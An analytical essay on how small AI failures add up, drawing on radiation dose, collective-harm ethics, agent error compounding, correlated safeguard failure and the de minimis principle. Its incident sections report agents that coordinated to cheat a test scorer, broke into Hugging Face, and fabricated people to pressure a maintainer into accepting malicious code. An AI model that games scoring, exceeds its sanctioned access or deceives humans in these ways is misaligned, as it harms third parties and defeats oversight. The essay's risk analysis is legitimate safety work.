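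For a risk assessment of ChatGPT, the relevant failure is a harmful response to someone in distress, whatever caused the distress. If 1% of the 1.2 million people received such a response, that would be 12,000 people a week, but the actual percentage is unknown. OpenAI reported that its new model behaved as intended in 91% of a set of difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. OpenAI chose those conversations because they were likely to go wrong, so the remaining 9% is not the failure rate in ordinary use.

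### Collective dose

Radiation experts add up small exposures using a standard measure called the collective dose, which is the sum of the doses that all members of a group receive, in man-sieverts. The collective dose is 100 man-sieverts if 1,000 workers receive 100 mSv each, and also if 10 million people receive 0.01 mSv each, about as much as they get from natural sources in a day and a half.

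Adding doses in this way assumes the linear no-threshold model, under which both groups would have the same number of extra cases. ICRP's *The 2007 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (2007) estimates the combined harm from cancer and heritable disease at about 5% per sievert, which implies about five cases in each group.

But the ICRP says that computing cancer deaths from trivial exposures to large populations "is not reasonable and should be avoided". Members of an OECD Nuclear Energy Agency committee had also found it "somewhat problematic" to add up very small doses over huge populations and long periods.

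The ICRP introduced collective dose mainly to compare ways of protecting workers. Suppose one method of repairing a reactor exposes 10 workers to 5 mSv each and another exposes 40 workers to 2 mSv each. The collective doses are 0.05 and 0.08 man-sieverts, so the first method is better by this measure. If the true risk per sievert is half the assumed value, the first method is still better, because the risk is halved for both. But any error in the assumed risk changes a prediction of deaths by the same factor.

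That error could be very large in the group of 10 million. Their dose is 2,000 times lower than 20 mSv, the level below which the results of the nuclear worker study were consistent with either harm or benefit. The number of extra cases could be zero or well above five, depending on the shape of the curve at such doses. The ICRP therefore recommends dividing a population into groups with similar doses and reporting each group's size, average dose and uncertainty separately.

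It also advises assessors to note that when the expected number of extra cases is below one, the most likely number is zero. This is correct but easy to misuse. For example, if a source of radiation has a collective dose of 18 man-sieverts, the expected number of cases is 0.9. The most likely outcome is no cases, with a probability of 41%, but there is a 59% chance of at least one. If the assessors of 100 such sources each entered zero, their total would be zero even though the expected number was 90.

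The ICRP's stated reasons for its warning are that the biology and statistics are very uncertain, and that people who quote the results tend to leave out the caveats. Neither reason implies that a tiny risk to each person doesn't count morally, however many people face it. The ICRP's principles also say that the number of people exposed should be as low as reasonably achievable, along with the size of their doses, which would make little sense if tiny risks to many people had no moral weight.

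The warning is therefore about uncertainty. If scientists could establish that 0.01 mSv would kill five of the 10 million people, those deaths would matter as much as five deaths among the workers. Each victim would lose just as much, even though nobody could identify them.

For AI, multiplying a harm by the number of users is therefore reasonable if someone has measured the harm at those users' actual level of exposure. If a trial found that an hour a day with a chatbot made people lonelier, an assessor could estimate the total effect on similar people who use it for an hour a day. Dividing the effect by 60 and applying it to a billion people who use it for a minute a day would repeat the mistake the ICRP warns against.

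### Effects too small to notice

In the radiation example, each person has a tiny chance of a grave harm. Philosophers have also asked about acts whose effects are too slight for anyone to notice. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers, each with one victim. At first, each torturer turns the switch on his victim's machine a thousand times. No single turn makes a noticeable difference, but together they cause severe pain. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, but now no torturer makes any victim's pain noticeably worse.

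Parfit concluded that each torturer still acts wrongly. An act that causes nobody perceptible harm may be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. He also thought that someone's pain could get slightly worse without them noticing.

This explains why the torturers cannot excuse themselves, but someone still has to decide which acts belong to the set. If a chatbot's answer slightly exaggerates a health risk, the relevant set might be all the answers from that model or from every chatbot. The combined harm might be negligible across one model's answers but serious across those of every chatbot.

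Shelly Kagan, in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), argued that we can judge each act by its own expected effect. Suppose a butcher orders 25 more chickens after every 25 sales. Most purchases change nothing, but one in 25 triggers an order for 25 chickens. The expected effect of buying one chicken is therefore (1/25) × 25, or one chicken.

The same reasoning can apply to the torturers. Suppose that each victim's pain actually rises in 20 equal steps, one for every 50 turns of the switch, and that nobody knows where the steps fall. Then:

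- chance that one turn triggers a step = 1/50
- size of each step = 1/20 of the full pain
- expected harm to one victim = (1/50) × (1/20) = 1/1,000 of the full pain
- expected harm to 1,000 victims = the full pain of one victim

On average, each torturer does as much harm as under the first arrangement.

This calculation requires the pain to rise in steps. Kagan argued that it must, because a victim who reports mild pain at the start and severe pain at the end must change their report at some point. Julia Nefsky, in *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm* (2011), objected that the report can change without a change in the pain. If you remove a heap of sand grain by grain, you will stop calling it a heap at some point, but the grain you removed just then made no more difference than the one before. If no single turn makes the pain worse, no turn can be the trigger that Kagan's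 calculation needs. Nefsky later argued that an act can help to bring about a result without making a difference to it, which is another way to explain why the torturers act wrongly.

Mark Budolfson's objection in *The Inefficacy Objection to Consequentialism and the Problem with the Expected Consequences Response* (2019) applies even when real triggers exist. Kagan's calculation assumes that every purchase is equally likely to trigger an order, but many supply chains have enough slack to absorb small changes. Suppose a shop sells about 15,000 chickens a month, with a standard deviation of 500, and will order 5,000 more only if sales exceed 18,000. If sales follow a bell curve, the chance that a particular purchase takes them past 18,000 is about one in 80 billion. The purchase's expected effect is then less than a ten-millionth of a chicken, compared with one chicken in Kagan's example.

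A shop with that much slack would waste thousands of chickens a month, so it would have a reason to order fewer. Across many shops and years, the average purchase might therefore have an effect much closer to Kagan's figure. But this needs checking, because dividing the total harm by the number of acts doesn't necessarily give the expected harm of one more act.

Spare capacity can absorb some kinds of AI failure but not others. If a team of human moderators has time to spare, one more AI-written complaint may have no effect. But a garbled answer wastes a few seconds for whoever reads it, even if there is spare capacity elsewhere in the system.

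These disputes matter less for a developer than for an individual user. Parfit's problem arises because each torturer controls only a thousandth of the total effect. A developer who releases a model that gives a billion slightly harmful answers causes all of those effects with one decision, like a torturer who turns every switch himself. The developer may still be able to justify the decision, but not by arguing that each answer made no noticeable difference.

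### Many slight harms against one grave harm

Suppose a developer has time to fix only one of two faults before a release. One will delay 100 million people by ten seconds each, and the other will kill one person. The delays add up to a billion seconds, or about 32 years, which is roughly how much life a person loses by dying in middle age. This sum is a reason to fix the delays only if slight harms to different people can add up to something as bad as one grave harm.

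Alastair Norcross argued in *Comparing Harms* (1997) that small harms to many people can together outweigh a large harm to one. His position, full aggregation, implies that some number of mild headaches would be worse than one person's death. One argument for it uses a series of small steps. A single death seems less bad than a very large number of people each losing both legs, which in turn seems less bad than a much larger number of people each suffering a slightly smaller injury. Repeating this step enough times leads to mild headaches. If each outcome is worse than the one before, and "worse than" carries through a series as "taller than" does, then the headaches are worse than the death.

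Norcross also pointed to speed limits. A lower limit would save lives, but most people think it acceptable to allow some additional deaths so that millions of drivers can arrive a little sooner. Critics reply that each driver accepts a small risk for their own convenience. Before anyone knows who will die, the policy may be in everyone's interest. That is not true when one identifiable person suffers for the convenience of others.

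The main difficulty for full aggregation is a case from T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). At a television station, equipment has fallen on Jones's arm and is giving him extremely painful electric shocks. To free him, the staff would have to interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for 15 minutes. The match will last another hour, and millions of people are watching. Scanlon thinks the staff should free Jones immediately, however many viewers there are. Under full aggregation, the staff should make him wait if enough people are watching.

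Scanlon argues that we have to be able to justify our principles to each person separately. Jones can object to an hour of agony, while each viewer can object only to missing 15 minutes of football. No viewer's objection is nearly as strong as his, and no single person experiences all the viewers' disappointment. By the same reasoning, the developer should prevent the death, however many people the delays affect.

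The main difficulty for this view is that numbers sometimes clearly matter. If a rescuer can save either one stranger or five, most people think the rescuer should save the five. Yet none of the five has a stronger objection to being left than the one does. Scanlon replied that one of the five balances the person on the other side, and the other four break the tie. This doesn't help when the harms are unequal. If the choice is between saving one life and preventing a million people from becoming paralysed, the person who would die has the strongest single objection, so the view favours saving that person. Scanlon considered letting harms nearly as serious as death count together, which would avoid this result but leads to a different theory.

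That theory is limited aggregation, which Alex Voorhoeve defends in *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014). It allows harms to add up only if each is serious enough compared with the gravest harm on the other side. A million cases of paralysis can therefore outweigh a death, but no number of ten-second delays can. This fits most people's judgements about both cases, but someone has to decide how serious a harm must be to count. It can also produce inconsistent rankings. Suppose that three faults in a medical AI system would have these effects:

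- A would kill one patient.
- B would make 1,000 patients deaf.
- C would cause a million patients to break a wrist.

Suppose fault A causes death, fault B causes deafness, and fault C causes broken wrists. Suppose also that deafness is serious enough to be weighed against death, and a broken wrist against deafness, but not a broken wrist against death. If B deafens enough people, fixing it takes priority over fixing A, and if C breaks enough wrists, fixing it takes priority over fixing B. But fixing A takes priority over fixing C, however many wrists C breaks, so none of the three faults can be ranked first.

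Voorhoeve avoids the circle by comparing every harm with the gravest one in the whole set of options. With all three faults on the list, broken wrists don't count, and the developer should fix B. But if a colleague has already fixed A, broken wrists count again, and the developer should fix C. The choice between B and C therefore depends on whether A is on the list, although A affects neither of them. An assessor using this method would have to review the ranking whenever somebody added or removed a grave failure.

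It also matters how slight harms are distributed among people. Ten million garbled answers that each waste one second could take one second from each of ten million people, or almost 28 hours from each of 100 people. A simple sum treats these cases alike. For Scanlon and Voorhoeve, each of the 100 people has a much stronger complaint than each of the ten million, so an assessor who follows either of them needs to count failures per user as well as per response. Even this calculation covers only harm to individuals, and would leave out any damage that accumulated small failures do to the institutions they share.

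## When small failures combine or build up

Counting failures per user still treats total harm as the sum of separate harms. This is accurate only if the damage from each failure doesn't depend on what else goes wrong, which is roughly true of garbled answers to unrelated questions. But if a mistake comes in the middle of a long piece of work, or two safeguards fail to catch the same danger, the total harm can be far larger than the sum.

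### Errors in long tasks

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. If a task takes 1,000 steps and each step has a 0.1% chance of an error that ruins the task, the chance that every step goes right is 0.999^1,000, or 37%, so the agent fails 63% of the time. If a chatbot gave 1,000 separate answers with the same error rate, one would be bad on average and the other 999 would still be useful.

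An agent that notices its errors can do much better. If it repairs a share r of them, the error rate per step falls from p to p(1 − r):

| Errors repaired | Chance that a 1,000-step task fails |
|---|---|
| None | 63% |
| 50% | 39% |
| 90% | 9.5% |
| 99% | 1.0% |

The table assumes that checking never introduces errors. If the agent fixes 90% of its errors but also turns one good step in 1,000 into a bad one, the task fails 67% of the time, which is worse than not checking. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, reports that models that correct their own reasoning without outside feedback do not reliably become more accurate, and sometimes become less accurate.

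Recovery also depends on whether anything reveals the error. In *ASIWorld* (2026), which tests agents in a simulated survival world, most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors, though often after much trial and error. They had more trouble when no error signal prompted them, and sometimes left out small steps at the end of a long job. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that agents seldom recovered from their first mistake and rarely noticed it, but calls this result directional because the samples were small.

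An average repair rate can hide the difference between errors that trigger a warning and errors that are silent. Suppose that 90% of errors trigger a warning and the agent repairs 99% of those, but it repairs none of the silent 10%. A 1,000-step task then fails about 10% of the time. Silent errors cause more than 90% of these failures, so making the agent better at handling warnings would hardly help.

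Researchers have checked the compounding formula against real agents. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) estimated how long a task can be, in human working time, before an agent's success rate falls to 50%. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord calculated that if the chance of failing in the next minute stayed constant, the success rate would fall to 80% at about a third of that length. Kwa and colleagues had found that it fell to 80% at only a quarter to a sixth of that length. As tasks get longer, the success rate therefore falls faster at first than the formula predicts, and more slowly later.

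Ord later concluded that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) objects that the data cannot show this, because tasks also differ in difficulty. If half of all tasks have an error rate of 0.19% per step and the other half 0.01%, then 47% of tasks fail in the first 1,000 steps, but only 20% of the survivors fail in the next 1,000. The failure rate drops because most of the hard tasks have already failed, even though no task becomes safer. Researchers have to run the same task many times to tell the two explanations apart.

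The formula still fits many tasks well. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) analysed 10,664 runs and found that a constant error rate per step gave the best fit for 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, success followed a threshold or cliff pattern, and strong models stayed almost perfect until the task reached a critical length. A developer who tested only shorter tasks would have had no warning of the drop.

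### Failures with a shared cause

Developers often rely on several checks, such as a filter on the user's request and another on the model's answer. Suppose two such checks each miss one dangerous case in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both checks miss only one case in a million. But double misses are much more common if whatever defeats one check tends to defeat the other, a problem engineers call common-cause failure.

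The simplest way to allow for it is the beta-factor model. Let q be the chance that one check misses a case, and β the share of its misses that come from a cause affecting every check. Then:

- chance that both miss through a shared cause = β × q
- chance that both miss independently = ((1 − β) × q)²

With q = 0.1% and β = 5%, these are 50 and 0.9 in a million, so the checks together miss about 51 cases in a million. Adding a third check of the same kind makes almost no difference:

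| Share of misses with a common cause (β) | Two checks miss, per million | Three checks miss, per million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.001 |
| 1% | 11 | 10 |
| 5% | 51 | 50 |
| 20% | 201 | 200 |

The model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause always defeats every check. Its main lesson is that β soon matters more than the number of checks. A developer can't work out β from the checks' individual miss rates, because a rate of one in 1,000 is compatible with any value of β. They have to look at the cases one check missed and count how many the other missed too. With β = 5%, in a test of 100,000 dangerous cases, the first check would miss about 100, and the second would miss about five of those. If the checks were independent, the second would probably miss none of them.

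Copies of one model are especially likely to fail for the same reason, because they have the same parameters and so the same gaps in what they learned. A second copy will probably catch a danger that the first missed only through bad luck in sampling, but every copy will miss a kind of danger that the model never learned to recognise. For example, a second copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite would have been a poor check on the multiplication that Kim and colleagues found it kept getting wrong. A different model may share fewer weaknesses, although developers often train their models on similar data. A limit on what an agent can access should share fewer still, because it doesn't depend on any model's judgement.

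### The Hugging Face incident

Agents can also fail together because they influence one another. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, intending each to work alone. Some found a way to leave messages for others, and a group of agents went on to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened. METR, which evaluates AI models, worked with a Redwood Research researcher and had access to about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning.

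About 1,200 agents used the main message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed, so they looked for ways to cheat. They attacked mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. They recognised this was outside their task but thought it would help the group.

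A failure rate per agent would have been misleading here. If OpenAI had launched 35,000 agents, the 700 attackers would be only 2% of them. But of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined it. These agents were not a random sample, since many were on the board to cheat. Testing agents one at a time would have missed this behaviour, because there would have been no group to join.

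Sharing also changes what agents can do, because the group's abilities then depend on its luckiest member rather than its typical one. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a one-in-1,000 chance of making a useful discovery. If they work alone, an average of 1.2 agents will have it. If they share everything, there is a 70% chance that at least one agent makes the discovery and passes it to all the others, so the average number who have it rises to about 840.

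METR concluded that the group reached several results that a single agent probably could not have reached, even running for a very long time, though METR did not run lone agents for comparison. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances so that others could learn from the outcome. Much of the group's effort may have been wasted, since the group had not found a general way to fool the scorer by the end of the period METR studied.

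The incident also shows how a mistake can spread. The agents soon worked out the answers that would have given them full marks, but the published description of the test led them to think that the scorer would also check how they had obtained those answers. OpenAI had not included such a check, but hundreds of agents kept looking for ways around it because they shared this false belief.

The investigation also faced a common-cause problem. METR had too many transcripts to read, so it used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, and about 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of that model. The analysis often adopted the attackers' point of view uncritically. In one case, it did not make clear that an agent had given a malicious code change a harmless description. METR had a second copy review the case, and that copy suggested that the first might have overstated the concern. METR found no sign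 of deliberate deception. One example is too little to estimate β, but it is a reason not to count two copies as two independent reviewers.

Later that month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem on a smaller scale. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, although AISI found no resulting harm.

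| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort, so they were not 19 separate incidents. The runs were not fully independent either, since one agent left public messages that later agents found and used. An analyst who treated the actions as independent would therefore be too confident about how often such behaviour occurs. The overall rate was 8% of runs, but Mythos 5's rate was 21%, much higher than the rest.

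### Risks that build up slowly

The combinations described so far take minutes or days. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) considers harms that build up over years. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse in humanity's prospects. The paper calls such a risk decisive if it comes from one abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, and accumulative if many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

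In her main example, set in 2040, years of AI-generated misinformation, surveillance, job losses and cyberattacks have left markets fragile and people distrustful. An attack then shuts down power grids on three continents. A healthier society might have restored order, but this one cannot cooperate well enough, and the crisis grows into war.

Disruptions accumulate when they cause damage faster than society can repair it. If society can repair ten units of damage a year, for example, causing eleven will add one unit to the total each year. According to the accumulative hypothesis, some disruptions, such as a loss of trust, also reduce society's capacity for repair, so a yearly amount of damage that was once harmless may start to build up.

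One objection is that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out or losing the ability to recover. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites the rapid spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects. But the world also recovered from the pandemic, so it is better evidence for how disruptions spread than for her claim that the damage could be permanent. Another objection is that nobody can predict how so many small disruptions will interact. She answers that this complexity is a reason to monitor them, but does not say where the critical thresholds lie. Until someone can estimate those thresholds, an assessor can use the hypothesis to decide what to watch, but not to calculate a probability.

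Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slow loss of human influence that doesn't need a final shock. Their argument has six premises:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve human interests fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to do so.
2. People keep them in line deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. They also do so without trying, because these systems depend on human work and thought.
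3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, as already happens in some states that live on oil revenue.
4. Where these systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may follow those incentives more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so a loss of influence in one can spread. For example, companies can turn economic power into political power.
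6. If they all drift away from human interests, people may eventually be unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps even to meet their basic needs.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Kulveit and colleagues note that workers have received about 60% of American national income for more than a century. This shows how much the economy depends on people, but because the share stayed stable through electrification and computers, it also suggests that societies adapt. They reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people free to move to others, whereas AI may compete with people at almost everything. Anyone who doubts that forecast has little reason to accept the conclusion.

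Another objection is that healthy institutions can correct unhealthy ones. A government could tax AI companies and share the money among people who had lost their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues answer that this would move the problem rather than solve it, because citizens would then depend on a government that no longer needed them. They add that companies and states face the same competitive pressure to replace people, so those that hold back may lose out.

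In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that increases the risk. People who lose work or autonomy tend to organise. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters have gone on strike for rules on the use of AI. Countries also differ in their laws and institutions, so a loss of influence in one need not become global.

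Resistance makes a smooth slide into disempowerment less likely, but it doesn't always succeed. Jedlička accepts that the effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived and that current protests are too small to stop the spread of AI. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to help governments prevent unrest. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether people will act while employers and governments still need them.

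An assessment that only adds up failures could miss this risk completely, because every AI system involved might do exactly what its user asked. Even the study of disempowerment in Claude conversations looked at individual users rather than institutions. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking other quantities, such as AI's share of economic output and the share of major business decisions that AI makes. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise treats much of the work needed to manage gradual loss of control as lying outside the model, in how societies integrate AI and meet people's needs.

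### Whether small failures predict large ones

If small failures sometimes lead to large ones, counting them might provide an early warning. In 1931, Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, published an estimate that for every major injury in industry, there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. Many safety managers concluded that reducing minor accidents would reduce major ones in proportion.

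Critics such as the safety engineer Fred Manuele objected that Heinrich's original records are unavailable, and that severe injuries often have different causes from minor ones. In 2005, a distillation tower overfilled at BP's refinery in Texas City, and the resulting explosion killed 15 people. Preventing slips and falls would not have prevented this, but an independent panel found that BP had mistaken falling rates of personal injury for evidence that its refining processes were safe.

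The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, uses a different method, called precursor analysis. For each event, its analysts estimate how likely damage to the reactor core was, given what had already gone wrong. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. Nobody was hurt, so it would have counted as an accident without injury in Heinrich's ratio. But the NRC put the probability of core damage at about 0.6%, well above the 0.1% threshold for a significant precursor.

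Precursor analysis fits AI incidents better than Heinrich's ratio does. Minor and severe AI failures often have different causes, so there is no reason to expect a fixed ratio between them. In Wang's test, two models with the same error rate differed greatly in how many of their errors were severe. Heinrich's ratio would predict about 0.06 major harms from AISI's 19 actions, whatever the actions were. A precursor analyst would focus on the agent that tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI concluded that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided through human vigilance, not a reliable technical barrier.

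Suppose maintainers catch 90% of such attempts. Then this one had a 10% chance of succeeding, and there would be a 65% chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds. A million garbled answers might pose no comparable danger. Small failures can still predict large ones when both have the same cause, which is why Anthropic could forecast the worst queries from others that came close.

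It is hard to estimate how much protection remained. Nuclear analysts have decades of records on pumps and valves, but nobody has such records for the people and filters that stop AI agents. An agent can also change its approach after a failure. The one in AISI's test considered adopting a new identity. Estimates may also soon be out of date. In September 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than the company's earlier models.

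Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, called the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence. To judge how close it came to something worse, investigators would need to know, among other things, which safeguards were active and whether the agents would have been willing to go further. METR has proposed asking both questions about such incidents, according to The Decoder. But the scope METR agreed on with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards and the agents' willingness to do greater harm, so METR's report cannot show how much protection was left.

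## Arguments for and against disregarding small risks

Under the de minimis principle, risk assessors may disregard a chance of disaster if it is small enough. The name comes from the legal maxim *de minimis non curat lex*, "the law does not concern itself with trifles."

Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020) point out in *Against the De Minimis Principle* that "small enough" can refer to probability or to expected loss. If the cut-off applies to probability, a risk below it counts as negligible however severe the outcome. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing a billion people is far below a cut-off of one in a million, but its expected loss is one death, the same as that of killing one person for certain.

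Adler (2007), in *Why De Minimis?*, gives a broader definition. A decision procedure contains a de minimis test if it requires the decision-maker to check whether an outcome's probability is below a low threshold, and if the result affects the choice. The decision-maker might ignore a risk below the threshold or only examine it less closely.

Someone who accepts a risk has weighed it first, whereas someone who applies the de minimis principle removes it before weighing anything against it.

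### From Buffon to one in a million

The idea of disregarding small risks began with a puzzle about gambling. In the St Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize starts at 1 écu and doubles with each tail. A prize of 2^k écus has a probability of 1/2^(k+1), so each possible prize adds half an écu to the expected winnings. There are infinitely many possible prizes, so the expected winnings are infinite, yet nobody would pay a fortune to play. In the early eighteenth century, the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested that people treat the tiny probabilities of the largest prizes as zero. Philosophers now call this Nicolausian discounting, according to the essay *Some thoughts on fanaticism*.

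In 1777, the French naturalist Buffon proposed a figure for a risk small enough to disregard. According to *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon's 'Essays on Moral Arithmetic'* (Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca, 2010), he noted that a man of 56 has no fear of dying on any given day, a risk his mortality tables put at about 1 in 10,000. He also had a child play the St Petersburg game 2,048 times, and the average prize was about 4.9 écus.

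Condorcet, a French mathematician of the next generation, looked for a difference in risk that people don't notice. By his figures, the chance of dying suddenly in a given week was 1 in 30,160 for a man in his late thirties and 1 in 24,960 for a man ten years older. The older man worries no more than the younger one, though his risk is higher by 1 in 144,768. A nineteenth-century treatise, *On the value of annuities and reversionary payments, with numerous tables*, dismissed any such fraction as arbitrary.

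The choice of cut-off makes little difference to the expected winnings in the St Petersburg game. They are 6.5 écus if we ignore every prize less likely than Buffon's cut-off, 8.5 with Condorcet's, and 9.5 with a cut-off of one in a million.

The one-in-a-million figure in modern regulation has a separate origin. Mantel and Bryan (1961), who worked on testing chemicals for cancer, defined "virtual safety" as a risk of one in 100 million, without deriving the number from anything. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) needed such a number because the law allowed farmers to give animals a carcinogenic drug only if an approved test found no residue in the meat. No test can confirm that there is no residue, as the Cato Institute's *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks* notes, so the agency had to decide how sensitive the test should be. According to *The DES "Sensitivity of the Method" rulemakings*,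 the FDA started from one in 100 million in 1973 and relaxed it to one in a million in its final rule of 1977. The figure then spread, but when Kelly (1991), in *The Myth of 10-6 as a Definition of Acceptable Risk*, asked agencies where it came from, none could document its origin.

American agencies use different cut-offs. According to Adler, the Environmental Protection Agency doesn't require the clean-up of an abandoned waste site if the added lifetime cancer risk is below one in a million, whereas the workplace safety agency leaves a carcinogen unregulated if the added risk over a working life is substantially below one in 1,000. The period a cut-off covers matters as much as the number. Buffon's cut-off of one in 10,000 applies to a single day. A lifetime risk of one in a million, spread evenly over 70 years, is about 2.5 million times smaller per day than his cut-off, rather than 100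 times smaller.

### The case for a cut-off

Suppose a team lists 10,000 ways a model might fail, and assessing each one takes a working day. One person would need 40 years to finish. Ignoring risks below a cut-off lets the team spend its time on the failures most likely to matter.

Chemical regulators had this problem by the 1980s. *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management*, a National Academies chapter that draws on work by Chris Whipple, gives as one reason for adopting a cut-off that chemists had learned to detect substances at parts per trillion. A decade earlier, regulators would have ignored these traces because nobody could find them. Carcinogens had also turned out to be common, so an agency responsible for all of them could not examine each in detail. A published cut-off also gives companies a predictable target and lets an agency make a decision when scientists cannot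 establish whether a low dose does harm.

The political advantage of a cut-off is more questionable. Some laws require safety whatever the cost, and a cut-off lets an agency set trivial risks aside without openly weighing lives against money. The National Academy of Engineering's *De Minimis Risk and Conflicting Social Objectives* (1986) presents this as useful, but the agency still makes the trade-off, and the public can no longer see it.

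Adler thinks that only the limits of real decision-makers could justify a cut-off, since a perfectly rational regulator with unlimited time would count everything. Real regulators cannot avoid using some cut-off. For example, infinitely many dose-response curves fit any set of data, and no analyst can consider them all. But Adler found no accepted method for deciding which cut-offs save enough effort to justify the mistakes they cause.

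The cost of analysis is a better reason to ignore risks with a low expected loss than to ignore risks with a low probability. If a failure could cost at most $100 a year, a $1,000 assessment is probably not worth commissioning. To know this, the assessor needs upper bounds on both severity and probability. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $10 billion has an expected loss of $10,000, so a $1,000 assessment might easily pay for itself.

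Estimates of tiny probabilities may also be too unreliable to act on. If an assessor cannot tell whether a precaution makes a remote catastrophe more or less likely, the possibility of that catastrophe is no reason to take the precaution. However, this argument concerns the quality of the evidence, so it would apply equally to a large probability that somebody had guessed.

### A million one-in-a-million risks

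Suppose that a regulator disregards any risk of death of one in a million or less, and that a million people each own a device that exposes them to exactly that risk. The expected number of deaths is one. What will actually happen depends on how the risks are related:

| Cause of the risk | Chance of at least one death | Average deaths if there are any |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one of the devices is lethal, and nobody knows which | 100% | 1 |
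| Each device may fail independently | 63% | 1.6 |
| A shared defect will make all the devices fail or none | 0.0001% | 1 million |

A regulator who judges each owner's risk separately would disregard all of these risks, including the one that is certain to kill somebody. Lundgren and Stefánsson argue that this cannot be right, because the point of the principle is to disregard risks that will almost certainly make no difference.

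The alternative is to apply the cut-off to the whole population. The regulator would then count the single lethal device and the independent failures. The shared defect would still fall within the cut-off, although it could kill a million people. (A cut-off on expected loss would treat all three alike.)

Applying the principle to the whole population also takes more knowledge than anyone has. In Lundgren and Stefánsson's example, a regulator considering a new chemical would have to include everyone it will ever affect and the other chemicals introduced later. The main reason for having a cut-off was to save effort, and one that requires this calculation doesn't. Their dilemma is that the principle either permits people to disregard deaths that are certain to happen or is too demanding to use.

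Any fixed threshold for negligible risk would allow many deaths in a large enough population. The philosopher Martin Peterson wrote that nobody seems to doubt that a lifetime risk of one in a trillion is negligible. Lundgren and Stefánsson reply that this risk would mean 100 million deaths in a population of 10^20.

Agencies can partly solve this problem by setting limits for groups of risks, such as everything that one facility releases. The National Academies chapter had already suggested this when it considered hundreds of chemicals in drinking water, each with a cancer risk of no more than one in ten million a year. An agency could extend this approach by dividing a total limit among the sources it expects. If it allows a total risk of one in a million and expects at most 100 sources, it can disregard any source with a risk below one in 100 million. The agency doesn't have to know how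 the risks are related, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their probabilities.

An upper bound of this kind is far easier to calculate than an exact total, but it requires a believable limit on the number of sources. A developer can count the failures it left out of its own assessment, whereas the number of AI systems that people will ever release is impossible to count.

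### Free precautions and strong evidence

Lundgren and Stefánsson also object to disregarding a risk completely when avoiding it has no downside. They imagine an analyst who ranks paints for a playground by their effect on health. Two paints are identical except that one slightly raises the risk of cancer in children with a very rare condition. If the analyst treats that risk as zero, the paints rank equally, although the safer one is at least as good in every possible situation and better in some. Decision theorists say the safer paint dominates the other, and almost all agree that nobody should choose a dominated option.

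Aven and Seif (2022), in *On the foundation and use of the de minimis principle*, defend the principle as useful for handling risk in practice. They argue that the dispute has relied too heavily on probability, and also consider views that include uncertainty in risk. On these views, two risks with the same probability can differ because one probability is based on weaker knowledge. This suggests a stricter principle, under which an assessor may disregard a risk only if its probability is low and the evidence for this is strong.

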